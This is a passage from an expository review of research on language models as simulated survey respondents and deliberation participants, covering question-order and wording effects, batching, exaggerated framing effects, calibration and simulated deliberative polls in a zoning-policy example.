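Swapping a and b changes nothing, so the result is the same in either order. With Gore's 68 percent, Clinton's 50 percent and r = 0.42, this rule predicts that 60 percent will call Gore honest and 58 percent Clinton when each comes second. The poll found 60 and 57. But the rule also predicts that 29 percent of people will give the two men different verdicts, and only about 22 percent did. It also predicts larger order effects when the two questions' yes shares are further apart, but Kang notes that the human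 data show almost no such relationship. A simulation that satisfies the equality, as human data do, may therefore have done so by a different process.

### An audit with almost no spread

In July 2026 Kang applied the test to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with 4 billion parameters. Armstrong later found that this model's direction of influence depended on its role. Kang used 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from past surveys. He asked the first question and recorded the probabilities of the two permitted answers, then put each answer into the conversation in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order.

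For 17 of the 18 pairs, the answers were nearly deterministic, meaning that one answer had over 99 percent of the probability in more than half of the recorded results. Telling the model to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll did not help much. The answers for seven of the eight pairs tested this way were still nearly deterministic.

Formally, the model violated the equality on 13 pairs and satisfied it on five. Neither result says much about how it answers, as one of the five shows:

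| Answers | Question A first | Question B first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to both | 38.7% | 0% |
| No to both | 61.3% | 100% |
| Different answers | 0% | 0% |

The equality holds exactly here, although changing the order removes all support on both questions. Kang ran each survey question with the letters A and B assigned to the options both ways, and the 38.7 percent is an artefact of averaging the results. The order effect behind this table was about 68 points with one assignment and 9 with the other. Swapping the letters changed whether the model satisfied the equality for four of the 13 pairs that used them.

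These probabilities cannot serve as a distribution of opinion. A poll in which 57 percent of Americans call Clinton honest measures how people differ from each other, while a next-token probability measures how strongly one prompt favors one continuation. Reading the probability as a poll result makes sense only if the model's probabilities spread out roughly as people's answers do. Read that way, a probability of 0.995 would mean that the public was almost unanimous. When probabilities are this extreme, a change of context tends to have either no visible effect or an enormous one, because the answer stays the same or flips completely. Adding the survey-respondent instruction moved q for one pair from −0.01 to −1.00, the most extreme value possible.

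Drawing a thousand answers from the same prompt would not solve this, since nearly all would be identical. With many different personas, some may answer yes and others no, but the result then depends on which personas the analyst chose and how strongly the model reacts to their descriptions. Changing how answers are collected can also affect the results. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several ways of getting closed-ended answers from models and found significant differences in the results.

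Kang tested one small model and does not generalize from it. Armstrong's data suggest that the problem is more widespread, at least among open models. Across the 19 post-trained models, in about two thirds of the question pairs, the model answered the second question with at least 99 percent probability when asked it alone. Some of those questions, such as whether chess is a game, have an obvious answer, so high confidence is reasonable. Kang recommends checking how many probabilities are close to 0 or 1 before interpreting them, which takes almost no effort.

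### Wording and item order in a Korean panel

Order also affects larger models' answers. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had two models answer a media-use questionnaire while playing about 8,000 Korean personas, with all the questions in one prompt. They compared the results with a national survey of 8,693 people.

The simulated panel badly underestimated how many people watch short videos, and Kim and Cho suspected the question's wording, which asked about a "short-form OTT service". In Korea, "OTT" suggests subscription streaming such as Netflix, so a literal reading excludes most of the places where people watch short videos. In July 2026 they tested a neutral version that named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share of personas who said they watched short videos rose from 31.6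 to 76.8 percent. With K-EXAONE, an open model from LG, it rose from 52.9 to 81.3 percent, though formatting errors removed so many of K-EXAONE's answers that the true shift could be as small as 11 points. No human respondents answered the neutral version, so it is unknown whether Koreans would react as strongly.

To test item order, Kim and Cho gave Gemini the questionnaire again in September 2026 with 1,141 usable personas. They kept the original order in three runs and shuffled the questions separately for each persona in a fourth.

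| Service | Survey | Fixed order | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI | 13.8% | 41.1% | 46.9% |
| Streaming (OTT) | 89.2% | 64.1% | 62.7% |
| YouTube | 93.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Short videos | 69.8% | 33.4% | 60.1% |
| Social networks | 61.4% | 49.5% | 53.2% |
| Messenger | 92.5% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| Metaverse | 5.5% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Paid subscriptions | 22.9% | 40.1% | 49.8% |
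| Average error | – | 16.8 points | 14.8 points |

The fixed-order runs differed by at most 2.8 points on any service, so chance does not explain the 26.7-point jump for short videos. In the fixed order, that question came right after the ones on streaming and YouTube, which may have lowered its answers.

Random order reduced the average error across the eight services only because answers about short videos improved. On the other seven, the average error rose from 14.0 to 15.5 points. Shuffling stops one fixed context from pushing every persona's answers in the same direction, but it does not correct the model's errors about generative AI or subscriptions.

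Wording moved Gemini's short-video figure by 45 points and order moved it by 27, but the two figures have different denominators, so they do not show that wording matters more. The real survey asks only streaming users about short videos, and the order experiment follows that rule by discarding the answers of personas who said they do not stream. The wording experiment did not keep the streaming answers, so its percentages cover all personas. If a change made 30 more personas in every 100 say yes, and all 30 were among the 64 who stream, the figure would rise by 30 points in the wording experiment and 47 in the order experiment. Kim and Cho also had no run with both the neutral wording and random order, so the two effects may overlap.

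### Context that decides whether there is an answer

A study of affordable housing is closer to the zoning analyst's problem. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models with 843 Americans who had rated their support for a housing project from 1 to 4, once for a site two miles from home and once for one an eighth of a mile away. People supported the nearby project less, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters.

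Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this, with an extra drop of 0.242 points among owners, but its result depended on which site came first. The two orders differed by 0.367 points, which implies an extra drop of about 0.06 when the nearby site came first and 0.43 when the distant one did. Both are further from the human figure than their average is. In people, the order made a difference of about 0.04 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether the model was more sensitive to order than people were.

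They then varied the text around the questions. Compared with asking Qwen to answer as the described resident, asking it to predict that resident's answer changed the overall effect of distance by 0.25 points, and asking it to complete a survey record changed it by 0.61 points. For comparison, the entire drop in support in Qwen's main run was 0.64 points.

Cai and colleagues put two blocks of questions before the housing items, separately and together. The shifts from each block alone add up to 0.75 points, but both blocks together shifted answers by only 0.29. An analyst therefore cannot measure the effect of each earlier question alone and add the results. The effects of identity cues were not additive either. In a separate experiment, Qwen's support for the nearby project was 0.20 points lower when the persona included only a party, no lower when it included only home ownership, and 0.03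 points lower when it included both.

For Mistral 7B, the context often determined whether the model gave a usable answer. It completed all 720 sessions of the main experiment, but only 171 of 720 when the preceding questions varied. Only 29 of 180 matched sets had valid answers in all four contexts, and all 29 described a Democrat. When the persona gave home ownership without a party, Mistral completed none of 120 sessions. An analyst who dropped the incomplete sessions would therefore have data that did not represent the intended population.

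These are small models, and newer ones fail less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost no personas in Kim and Cho's main runs. In one of those runs, K-EXAONE lost 1.8 percent of personas overall but 7.5 percent of men in their forties, so failures can be concentrated in some groups even when the overall rate is low.

Text the model writes itself is also context. When Cai and colleagues asked three models for a short explanation before each choice, between 21 and 35 percent of the choices differed from those given without an explanation. When the explanation came after the choice, between 1 and 21 percent differed.

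### Many questions in one prompt

Fresh sessions avoid these dependencies but are expensive, because every prompt repeats the instructions and the persona. Batching means putting several questions in one prompt. If the repeated text has L tokens, each question has about s tokens, and N questions go into batches of C, the input shrinks from

N × (L + s) to (N / C) × L + N × s

In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the World Values Survey averages 491 tokens of shared context and 71 tokens per question. At those lengths, asking 40 questions separately takes about 22,500 tokens, while asking them in five batches of eight takes about 5,300. The actual saving is smaller because they also include some of the respondent's real answers to other questions as examples. Across four surveys and four models, their method cut tokens by 30 to 71 percent and ran 3.3 to 14 times faster. They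 estimate that predicting every answer in the World Values Survey one question at a time would cost at least $58,552 with Claude Fable 5.

Batching also made the predictions more accurate in 46 of 48 configurations. Earlier answers may not be the cause, because the questions in a batch also shared a larger pool of real answers. But accuracy fell when the researchers put questions and examples in random order, and fell further when they grouped unrelated questions together. Each answer in a batch therefore depends on the other questions in the batch and on its position among them.

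When a model answers several questions in one batch, a wording effect on one question can spread to later ones. Suppose a new wording raises the yes share on a rent question by 6 points, and simulated residents who say yes to it are 20 points more likely to support a zoning change in a later question than those who say no. Support for the zoning change then rises by 0.06 × 0.20, or 1.2 points, even though the wording of the zoning question stayed the same. Mistakes can spread in the same way, so 40 batched answers contain less independent information than 40 separate ones.

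An analyst comparing two wordings of a zoning question should run each in a separate prompt, because otherwise the model's answer to the first becomes context for the second. Both prompts should have the same neighbouring questions in the same positions. Repeating the comparison with the questions in several different orders would show whether the gap between the wordings comes from the zoning question or from the questions around it.

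## Whether simulated framing effects match human ones in size

Suppose the analyst puts the zoning question to a silicon sample in separate prompts, half of which begin with a paragraph about housing costs. Simulated support is 20 points higher with the paragraph. A campaign that showed the same paragraph to real residents would probably not see a 20-point difference, because simulations predict the direction of a framing effect much better than its size.

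### Direction, ranking and size

A simulated framing effect has the right direction if support moves the same way as it does among people. A set of simulated effects has the right ranking if the frames that move people most also move the simulated respondents most. The effects have the right size if the numbers themselves agree. A simulation can meet one of these standards and fail another, as in this invented example, which gives each frame's effect on support for the zoning change:

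| Introduction about | People | Simulation A | Simulation B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Housing costs | +4 points | +21 | +1 |
| Climate | +2 | +9 | +4 |
| Fairness to renters | +1 | +6 | +2 |
| Neighbourhood character | −3 | −16 | −2 |

Both simulations predict the direction of every framing effect correctly. Simulation A's effects are about five times too large, with a typical error of 11.5 points, but their correlation with the human effects is 0.998 because multiplying every effect by the same number doesn't change a correlation. Simulation B's typical error is 1.9 points, but its correlation is 0.68 and it ranks the best frame third. A would therefore be better for choosing a campaign leaflet, and B for estimating support after the leaflet has gone out.

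Matching the direction of a human effect is the easiest standard to meet. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments on real-world behavior and were right 78 percent of the time. Experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were harder to predict, and a zoning dispute can involve all of these. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, turned each person's record in a survey experiment on judging accuracy into a prompt, had models answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and ran the same statistical analysis on the human and model answers. The models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but the sizes of the effects and the kinds of people they were strongest for varied from model to model.

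### Four news frames and five kinds of spending

The closest test for political framing uses an experiment that the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Mummolo published in 2017 and Alexander Coppock later repeated. People read a news-style text about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus, then rated federal spending in those four areas and on help for the poor. A control group rated the spending without reading a text. The four texts and five spending areas give 20 framing effects. Four of these are "on-topic", such as the effect of the crime text on support for crime spending.

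In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (November 2026), Bang, Kim and Min simulated 400 respondents for each frame, using two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and two kinds of persona. The demographic persona gave age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The richer persona added how closely the person follows politics, how much they care about six values, and how their views on each issue differ from those of people with similar politics. The table gives the average on-topic effect, in standard deviations of the human control group's answers, and the correlation between the 20 simulated effects and the 20 human ones.

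| | Qwen effect | Qwen correlation | Gemma effect | Gemma correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.10 | – | 0.10 | – |
| Demographic personas | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Demographic personas, calibrated | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Richer personas | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Richer personas, calibrated | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

If opinion follows a bell curve and starts out evenly split, an effect of 0.10 raises support from 50 to 54 percent, an effect of 0.39 raises it to 65 percent, and an effect of 0.64 raises it to 74 percent. Ratios are unstable when the human effect is this small. The effect of 0.64 is more than six times the human estimate of 0.10, but it would be less than five times the true human effect if that were 0.14. Even so, no plausible human figure would make any row of the table accurate.

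The frames probably also changed answers about types of spending they did not mention. Across all 20 effects, the uncalibrated demographic personas on Qwen had a typical error of 0.44. If the four on-topic errors were each about 0.54, they account for 30 percent of the total squared error, which leaves a typical error of about 0.41 for the other 16 effects. A campaign that used this simulation to test whether a message about crime would also change views on health care would therefore probably get a badly wrong answer.

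The correlation of 0.85 is also less impressive than it looks. A simulation would correlate with the human results even if it captured only obvious differences, such as a text about crime affecting views on crime spending more than views on health spending. The zoning analyst has the harder task of ranking several frames about the same policy.

### Why calibration did not help

Bang and colleagues calibrated the simulated answers with a rule that converts them into human-like ones. They fitted the rule separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans so that answers in the simulated control group had the same distribution as answers in the human control group. They then applied the same rule to the answers of simulated respondents who had read a frame.

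Suppose 50 percent of the simulated control group says yes to a yes/no question, compared with 60 percent of the real one. The rule changes a fifth of the simulated no answers to yes, which brings the simulated control group to 60 percent. If 70 percent of the simulated respondents who read a frame say yes, the same rule changes a fifth of their 30 percent no answers to yes, for a total of 76 percent. Calibration therefore reduces the simulated effect from 20 points to 16. The calculation does not use the human effect, so there is no reason for the result to match it.

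With more answer options, a rule of this kind can also enlarge effects, and here it did so slightly, probably because simulated answers within each party were less spread out than human ones. Spreading them out to match the human distribution also widens the gap between the control group and the group that read a frame.

Bang and colleagues could have forced a match by also fitting the rule to the framed groups, but the simulation would then have copied the human effects instead of predicting them. A city that polls residents once under a neutral wording can likewise correct the simulated starting level, but it would not know how strongly residents react to a frame.

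### Predicting hundreds of effects

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues ran a much broader test with GPT-4. Their earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects in 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. For each experiment, they had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans shown different versions of the materials, then compared the average answers for each version. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts but systematically overestimated the effects. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who was not part of the team, puts the overestimate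 at about a factor of two.

GPT-4 might have done well because its training data described the experiments. To check this, the team separately analyzed studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff. In the working paper, the correlation for these studies was 0.90, so GPT-4 could rank effects without having memorized the results. Open-weight models also produced high correlations.

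The correlation was lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which are experiments that test many treatments at once. We would expect this if the treatments within a megastudy have similar effects. Suppose each prediction equals the true effect plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, as they might across experiments on unrelated subjects, the correlation between prediction and truth is 5/√(5² + 3²), or 0.86. If they have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation is 2/√(2² + 3²), or 0.55, even though the predictions are just as accurate. A set of zoning frames is more like a megastudy, so the correlation of 0.85 overstates how well a model would rank them. But the model did about as well as pooled experts on the megastudies too, so an analyst who distrusts its ranking has no obviously better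 forecaster.

### Equivalent questions

Equivalence framing is a stricter test than any of these experiments, but its standard example, the disease problem, suits language models poorly because the problem and its results must appear many times in the training text. A model that repeated Tversky and Kahneman's published percentages would show a gap of 50 percentage points between the "lives saved" and "lives lost" wordings. That would exaggerate the human effect, which was only about half as large in Klein and colleagues' newer samples as in the original, measured in standard deviations.

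Tuning a model can also make its framing effects match human ones. CoBRA, a toolkit presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, uses classic experiments to set how strongly a simulated agent shows a cognitive bias. If a researcher has adjusted a model until it reproduces the human effect on one problem, that match is no evidence that the model will reproduce the human effect on a question about zoning.

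Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder used less familiar material in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), comparing several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. People tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing, and the models showed more of this omission bias than people did. A second study with 474 people varied the question so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Unlike people, most of the models tended to answer "no" under both wordings, so their decision could change with the wording.

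A single question cannot separate omission bias from a preference for the word "no". Suppose people split evenly on a dilemma, but a model says no to "Should she act?" 80 percent of the time and no to "Should she hold back?" 60 percent of the time. It favors acting in 20 percent of answers to the first question and 60 percent of answers to the second. The average is 40 percent, so the model leans 10 points towards inaction, and its preference for "no" shifts each result by another 20 points. Anyone who asked only the first question would attribute all 30 points to omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (2026) aims to measure omission bias in a way that does not depend on the framing.

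The lean towards "no" is a different kind of failure from the oversized news-frame effects. People also reacted to the news frames, so dividing the simulated effect by some number would at least bring it closer to the human one. That doesn't work for the lean towards "no", because the human effect is about zero and no division produces that. Correcting the lean would require a method like Huang's, which separates a model's stance from the effects of position, word and verdict.

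Cheung and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, and concluded that post-training probably causes both biases. If so, the biases came from training the models to be assistants, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble public opinion.

### Why simulated people react too strongly

A demographic persona contains no view on crime spending, so if the prompt also includes a news text about crime, only that text bears directly on the question. Real people have usually heard such arguments before and already have some opinion. The richer personas include opinions, for example by stating that the person's views on an issue are somewhat more conservative than those of people with similar politics. These personas removed 46 percent of the excess effect on Qwen and 40 percent on Gemma.

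This supports the idea that simulated respondents have too few fixed attitudes, but it does not prove it. The richer personas are also longer, and any extra text might dilute the frame. In a separate test of how a persona's answers relate to each other, Bang and colleagues replaced the added attitudes with hobbies and routines, and most of the benefit disappeared. Researchers would need to repeat that comparison on the news frames to know whether the same is true of framing.

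A model's answer depends almost entirely on what is in the prompt, which includes both the persona and the frame. This could explain why a frame moves simulated respondents too much even though Suchecki and Florès found that the persona determines too much of their answers.

Inattention among people would also widen the gap, because some survey respondents skim or skip the text, whereas a model processes every word. If some people take in the frame and the rest do not react, the average effect is the effect on those who read it multiplied by their share of the sample. Inattention could explain the whole gap between Qwen's 0.64 and the human 0.10 only if about 16 percent of the human participants took in the text (0.10/0.64), which seems too low. It could explain GPT-4's twofold overestimate if half of them did, which is more believable for some online surveys. Researchers could test this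 by comparing the simulated effect with the effect among people who correctly answer a question about the text.

A model might exaggerate framing effects because it recognizes the type of experiment. Remembering the results of Hopkins and Mummolo's study should have made the simulated effects smaller, because the human effects were small, but a model could recognize the type of study without knowing the result. A news text followed by a question on the same subject looks like a persuasion experiment, and a model trained on many descriptions of successful ones may produce the change of opinion they describe. The check on unpublished studies does not rule this out, since it shows that the ranking does not depend on memory but does not explain why the effects are too large. Disguising the format, for instance by placing unrelated questions between the text and the spending items, would test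 this explanation, provided that human participants got the same questions.

Low variance among simulated answers, which researchers often mention, can make a standardized framing effect larger for simulated respondents than for people even when the frame moves both groups equally. A standardized effect is a difference in averages divided by a standard deviation. Suppose a frame moves both groups by 0.3 points on a rating scale. If human answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the human effect is 0.20. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the simulated effect is 0.50. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation therefore inflates the simulated effect relative to the human one when nearly all simulated respondents give the same answer, as Smith found with Pew's digital twins.

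Bang and colleagues avoided this by dividing every effect by the human standard deviation, so the excess in their results is a real difference in how far the averages moved. Low variance could still contribute indirectly, because a frame can move many simulated respondents at once if they are all close to the point where they would switch answers, while real people are spread out and only a few are near that point. But making the answers more random did not remove the excess. At a temperature of 2, the calibrated effect of the demographic personas fell from 0.69 to 0.55 on Qwen and rose from 0.48 to 0.49 on Gemma.

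The best-supported explanation for the oversized effects is that the personas had too few fixed attitudes, but even with the richer personas, the simulated effects were three to five times as large as the human ones.

### Using the results on zoning

To correct the 20-point effect of the housing-cost paragraph for exaggeration, the analyst would need human results on similar frames, because the size of the exaggeration seems to depend on the model, the persona and the kind of experiment. Dividing by GPT-4's factor of two would give a real effect of 10 points, while dividing by the factor of 6.3 for demographic personas on Qwen would give about 3 points.

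Exaggeration does even more damage when researchers use a simulation to decide how many people to survey. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of δ between two groups when support is near 50 percent, a split-ballot experiment needs about 3.92/δ² people in each group. If researchers plan for a 20-point effect, they need 98 people per group, but if the real effect is 4 points, they need about 2,450. Overestimating the effect fivefold therefore makes the planned survey 25 times too small. With 98 people per group, the chance of detecting the real effect is only about 9 percent, and the city might conclude that framing makes no difference.

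Screening is a better use because it depends on the direction and ranking of effects. An analyst with 30 candidate introductions could simulate all of them, drop those that clearly do little, and test the rest on people. Close calls should stay in the human test. If two frames move simulated support by 20 and 17 points and the effects are five times too large, the real difference is 0.6 points, far smaller than the errors in the ranking. The results of Ashokkumar and colleagues support this use, and Bickley notes that the model's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

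Using simulations to screen frames for particular groups is riskier. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47 percent of the interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a frame works better on renters than on homeowners. A simulation could therefore correctly identify the leaflet that works best across the whole city but misjudge which one works best for each group.

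Training on human experiments may improve all of this. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model's answer distributions were 26 percent closer to the human ones than the original model's were. They too propose using their model to screen hypotheses. However, closer distributions do not guarantee more accurate effects. A simulation that is 5 points too high both with and without a frame gets the effect exactly right. If it is instead 2 points too low without the frame and 2 points too high with it, its distributions are closer to the human ones, but the effect is 4 points too large.

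*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between exploring which effects might exist and confirming that they do. Better prompts and fine-tuning can make a simulation useful for exploration, but they don't statistically guarantee that its effects match those in people. The city can use its silicon sample to choose which introductions to test, but it would need a split-ballot experiment with real residents to measure how many points each one shifts responses.

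## Framing in simulated and AI-assisted deliberation

A split-ballot experiment shows how residents react to an introduction when they answer alone. The city could instead have residents study the zoning plan, discuss it and then vote. It could also simulate that discussion with language models, or have a model help real residents write a joint statement. Advocates of deliberation expect discussion to make people less dependent on the question's wording, but a deliberation also involves far more wording than a poll.

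### Where wording enters

Someone has to write text at every stage of a deliberation, and each text can favor one side.

| Stage | Example from a zoning deliberation |
| --- | --- |
| Remit question, which sets the task | "How should the city end single-family zoning?" leaves no room for keeping it |
| Briefing material | Ten pages on rents and one paragraph on parking |
| Opening opinions | "What worries you about the change?" draws out objections |
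| Moderator's prompts | "Can we find a compromise?" discourages people who want a plain yes or no |
| Drafting of statements | "Gentle density" and "apartment blocks" can describe the same buildings |
| Slate put to a vote | Every statement on the list assumes some new construction |
| Final summary | "Most residents backed the change" omits the conditions they attached |

Early wording also limits what can happen later. A deliberative poll surveys a sample of the public, has them read briefing material and hold small-group discussions, and then surveys them again. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that participants still choose among options that the organizers fixed in advance.

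Real participants can object to a loaded remit question or mention something the briefing omits. A simulated participant has only the prompt and what the model learned in training, so findings about simulated deliberation are weak evidence about deliberation among people, and vice versa.

### Simulated participants who change sides alone

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulated participants persuade each other. It uses eight policy questions from two Korean national surveys, including whether environmental protection or economic growth should come first. Six models answered the questions as 640 Korean personas. The researchers then put the personas in rooms of six, three on each side, for three rounds of discussion. Each persona privately chose a side before the discussion and after every round.

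With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, between 35 and 50 percent of agents changed sides, depending on the question, and on six of seven questions the even split became a clear majority. Persuasion between agents seems to explain little of this change. The researchers also ran the same agents in a "sealed monologue", in which each agent spoke three times and saw only its own earlier contributions, and the groups finished with nearly the same splits. On the question about the environment and growth, an average of 5.7 of the six agents favored the environment at the end, whether or not they could see what the others said. Across the six models, 41 to 50 percent of agents changed sides in discussion and 39 to 44 percent in monologue.

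The other agents did have some influence. For GPT-6-sol, the final count in a room differed between discussion and monologue by 0.32 agents more than between two runs of the monologue. Most of that difference came from the one question on which the personas started out closely divided.

The agents could change sides so easily because the conversation didn't include their private answers, so an agent had no record of the side it had chosen when it began to speak. Its "change of mind" is a difference between its answers to two prompts, one with only the question and one that also contains some discussion. Asking GPT-6-sol the question again without any discussion changed 16 percent of answers but left the rooms close to evenly split. Most of the shift towards one side therefore seems to come from the arguments an agent writes for itself.

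Jang and colleagues then added a line to the first speaking prompt telling the agent which side it supported. The table shows how many agents changed sides over three rounds. The last column gives the results when the final survey left out the agent's own earlier statements.

| Model | Side not restated | Side restated | Side restated, own contributions hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-sol | 48% | 0% | 14% |
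| GPT-6-luna | 49% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 1% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46% | 11% | 43% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 44% | 5% | 32% |

The line appeared only in the first round, but it led the agent to argue for that side, and those arguments anchored its later answers. Hiding the arguments from the survey restored much of the movement in its answers. The agent might be staying consistent with what it had said or treating "You support" as an instruction, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Either way, including the line would lead a researcher to describe the public as stubborn rather than open-minded.

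Reading the transcripts would not reveal the problem. Two other models rated the discussions on measures that political scientists use for human debates. Discussions in which no agent changed sides scored at least as high as the others on giving reasons, showing respect and responding to earlier points.

### A test against a real deliberative poll

In 2017 a South Korean citizens' panel considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among panel members who chose a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after they had studied the issue and 59.2 percent after a three-day session. These figures make the panel look more settled than it was because they exclude undecided members, whose share fell from 35.8 to 3.3 percent. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent and support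 for halting from about 28 to 39 percent. About a third of the panel made up their minds during the process, and wording is most likely to influence people without a settled view.

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents per model from the records of real respondents and took them through the same stages. The table shows support for resuming among those who chose a side. In the run behind the second column, the researchers called the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2" and left out the date.

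| | First answer | First answer, fictional name | After reading summaries | After discussion | After monologue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real panel | 57.0% | – | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 42.8% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 43.2% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 27.7% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
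| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 90.4% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

All six models ended with a majority for halting, while the real panel favored resuming. GPT-6-luna's support for resuming fell by 18 points during the discussion and by about 20 points in the monologue run, which had no exchange of arguments. Someone who saw only the discussion result could easily misread it as evidence that the arguments against nuclear power were more persuasive.

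The briefing material also had a large effect. The agents read two summaries of almost equal length, one for each side, in random order. Reading them lowered support for resuming in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points. Support in the real panel rose slightly, but the panel had studied much more than two short summaries. Even with almost equal space for each side, the briefing was clearly not neutral for these models.

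Changing the name of the reactors lowered initial support in five of the six models, by 26 points in GPT-6-luna. The change tested whether the models were relying on memory, since all six could recall that the real panel had recommended resuming. The drop is consistent with memory having raised support for Shin-Kori, but other associations with the real name and date could also have raised it. A city that simulates a deliberation about a well-known local dispute would face the same uncertainty.

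In a further test, the researchers gave each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the argument's source label. With GPT-6-sol, 93 percent of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own last statement, 75 percent when it had no label, 34 percent when it was labelled as coming from an expert and 18 percent when it was labelled as coming from another participant. Someone comparing a simulated expert hearing with a simulated group discussion could therefore mistake an effect of these labels for a difference in persuasiveness.

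Telling agents their respondent's real first answer brought the final result closer to the panel's. This is weak evidence for the simulation, because the agents mostly took the side they were told. When an agent was told a side that contradicted its own latest answer, it ended on that side 88 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

### Telling agents how to deliberate

Better instructions might produce better deliberation. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares two sets of instructions across 1,980 runs with five agents each. The runs cover 11 model configurations and 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The basic prompt stated that the agents were in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate. The normative prompt added instructions to be respectful, give reasons, consider the common good, develop a shared understanding and avoid premature consensus. In a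 third condition, agents answered the survey twice without discussion.

The outcome measure is the Deliberative Reason Index, which does not reward agreement as such. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "housing costs are too high", and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers compute how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings correlate. With C for ratings, P for rankings and ρ for the correlation, the index is

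DRI = 1 − 2 × average over pairs of |ρ(C) − ρ(P)|

If two residents' ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.2, the correlations differ by 0.4, so the index for that pair is 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.2. The index would be 1 if both correlations were 0.6 or both were −0.6, because it measures consistency, meaning how closely the pair's level of agreement about policy matches their level of agreement about the reasons.

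In the human assemblies, deliberation raised the index by 0.099 on average. The models' gain was about 0.029 with the normative prompt, but the 95 percent interval, from −0.004 to 0.076, includes zero. With the basic prompt, the gain was smaller and also not reliably different from zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, was for deliberation about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The effect was negative for Swiss health care reform and a policy on begging in Uppsala.

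Some of the gain under the normative prompt could come from agents following instructions. The goal stated in the prompt was a shared understanding, which is close to what the index measures. The second survey also included each agent's previous answers and an instruction to update them "based on the deliberation". An agent that changed its answers to follow this instruction would look the same in the data as one persuaded by an argument. The condition without discussion corrects for ordinary variation between two surveys, but not for the effect of instructing an agent to learn from a transcript.

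The simulated groups also started far less diverse, with an average distance of about 6.5 between two participants' answers, compared with 18.8 in the human assemblies. People's answers moved closer together during deliberation, while the models' moved slightly further apart. Flechtner then gave agents personas based on the views of real participants, which raised the distance to 27.7 but did not improve the index. These agents came to agree more on the considerations but not on the policy rankings, whereas people had converged more on the rankings. The persona prompt told agents to hold their viewpoint consistently, which could explain why they didn't converge on the rankings, but not why they did on the considerations.

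Both studies therefore recommend a narrower role for simulation. Jang and colleagues suggest using it to collect arguments for people to consider, although they had no human data to test whether these cover the points people would raise. The zoning analyst could still use an argument that the briefing missed, even if the simulated vote had no value.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for helping real people deliberate is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants, in small groups whose members never spoke to each other directly. A discussion of one question took about 15 minutes and went as follows:

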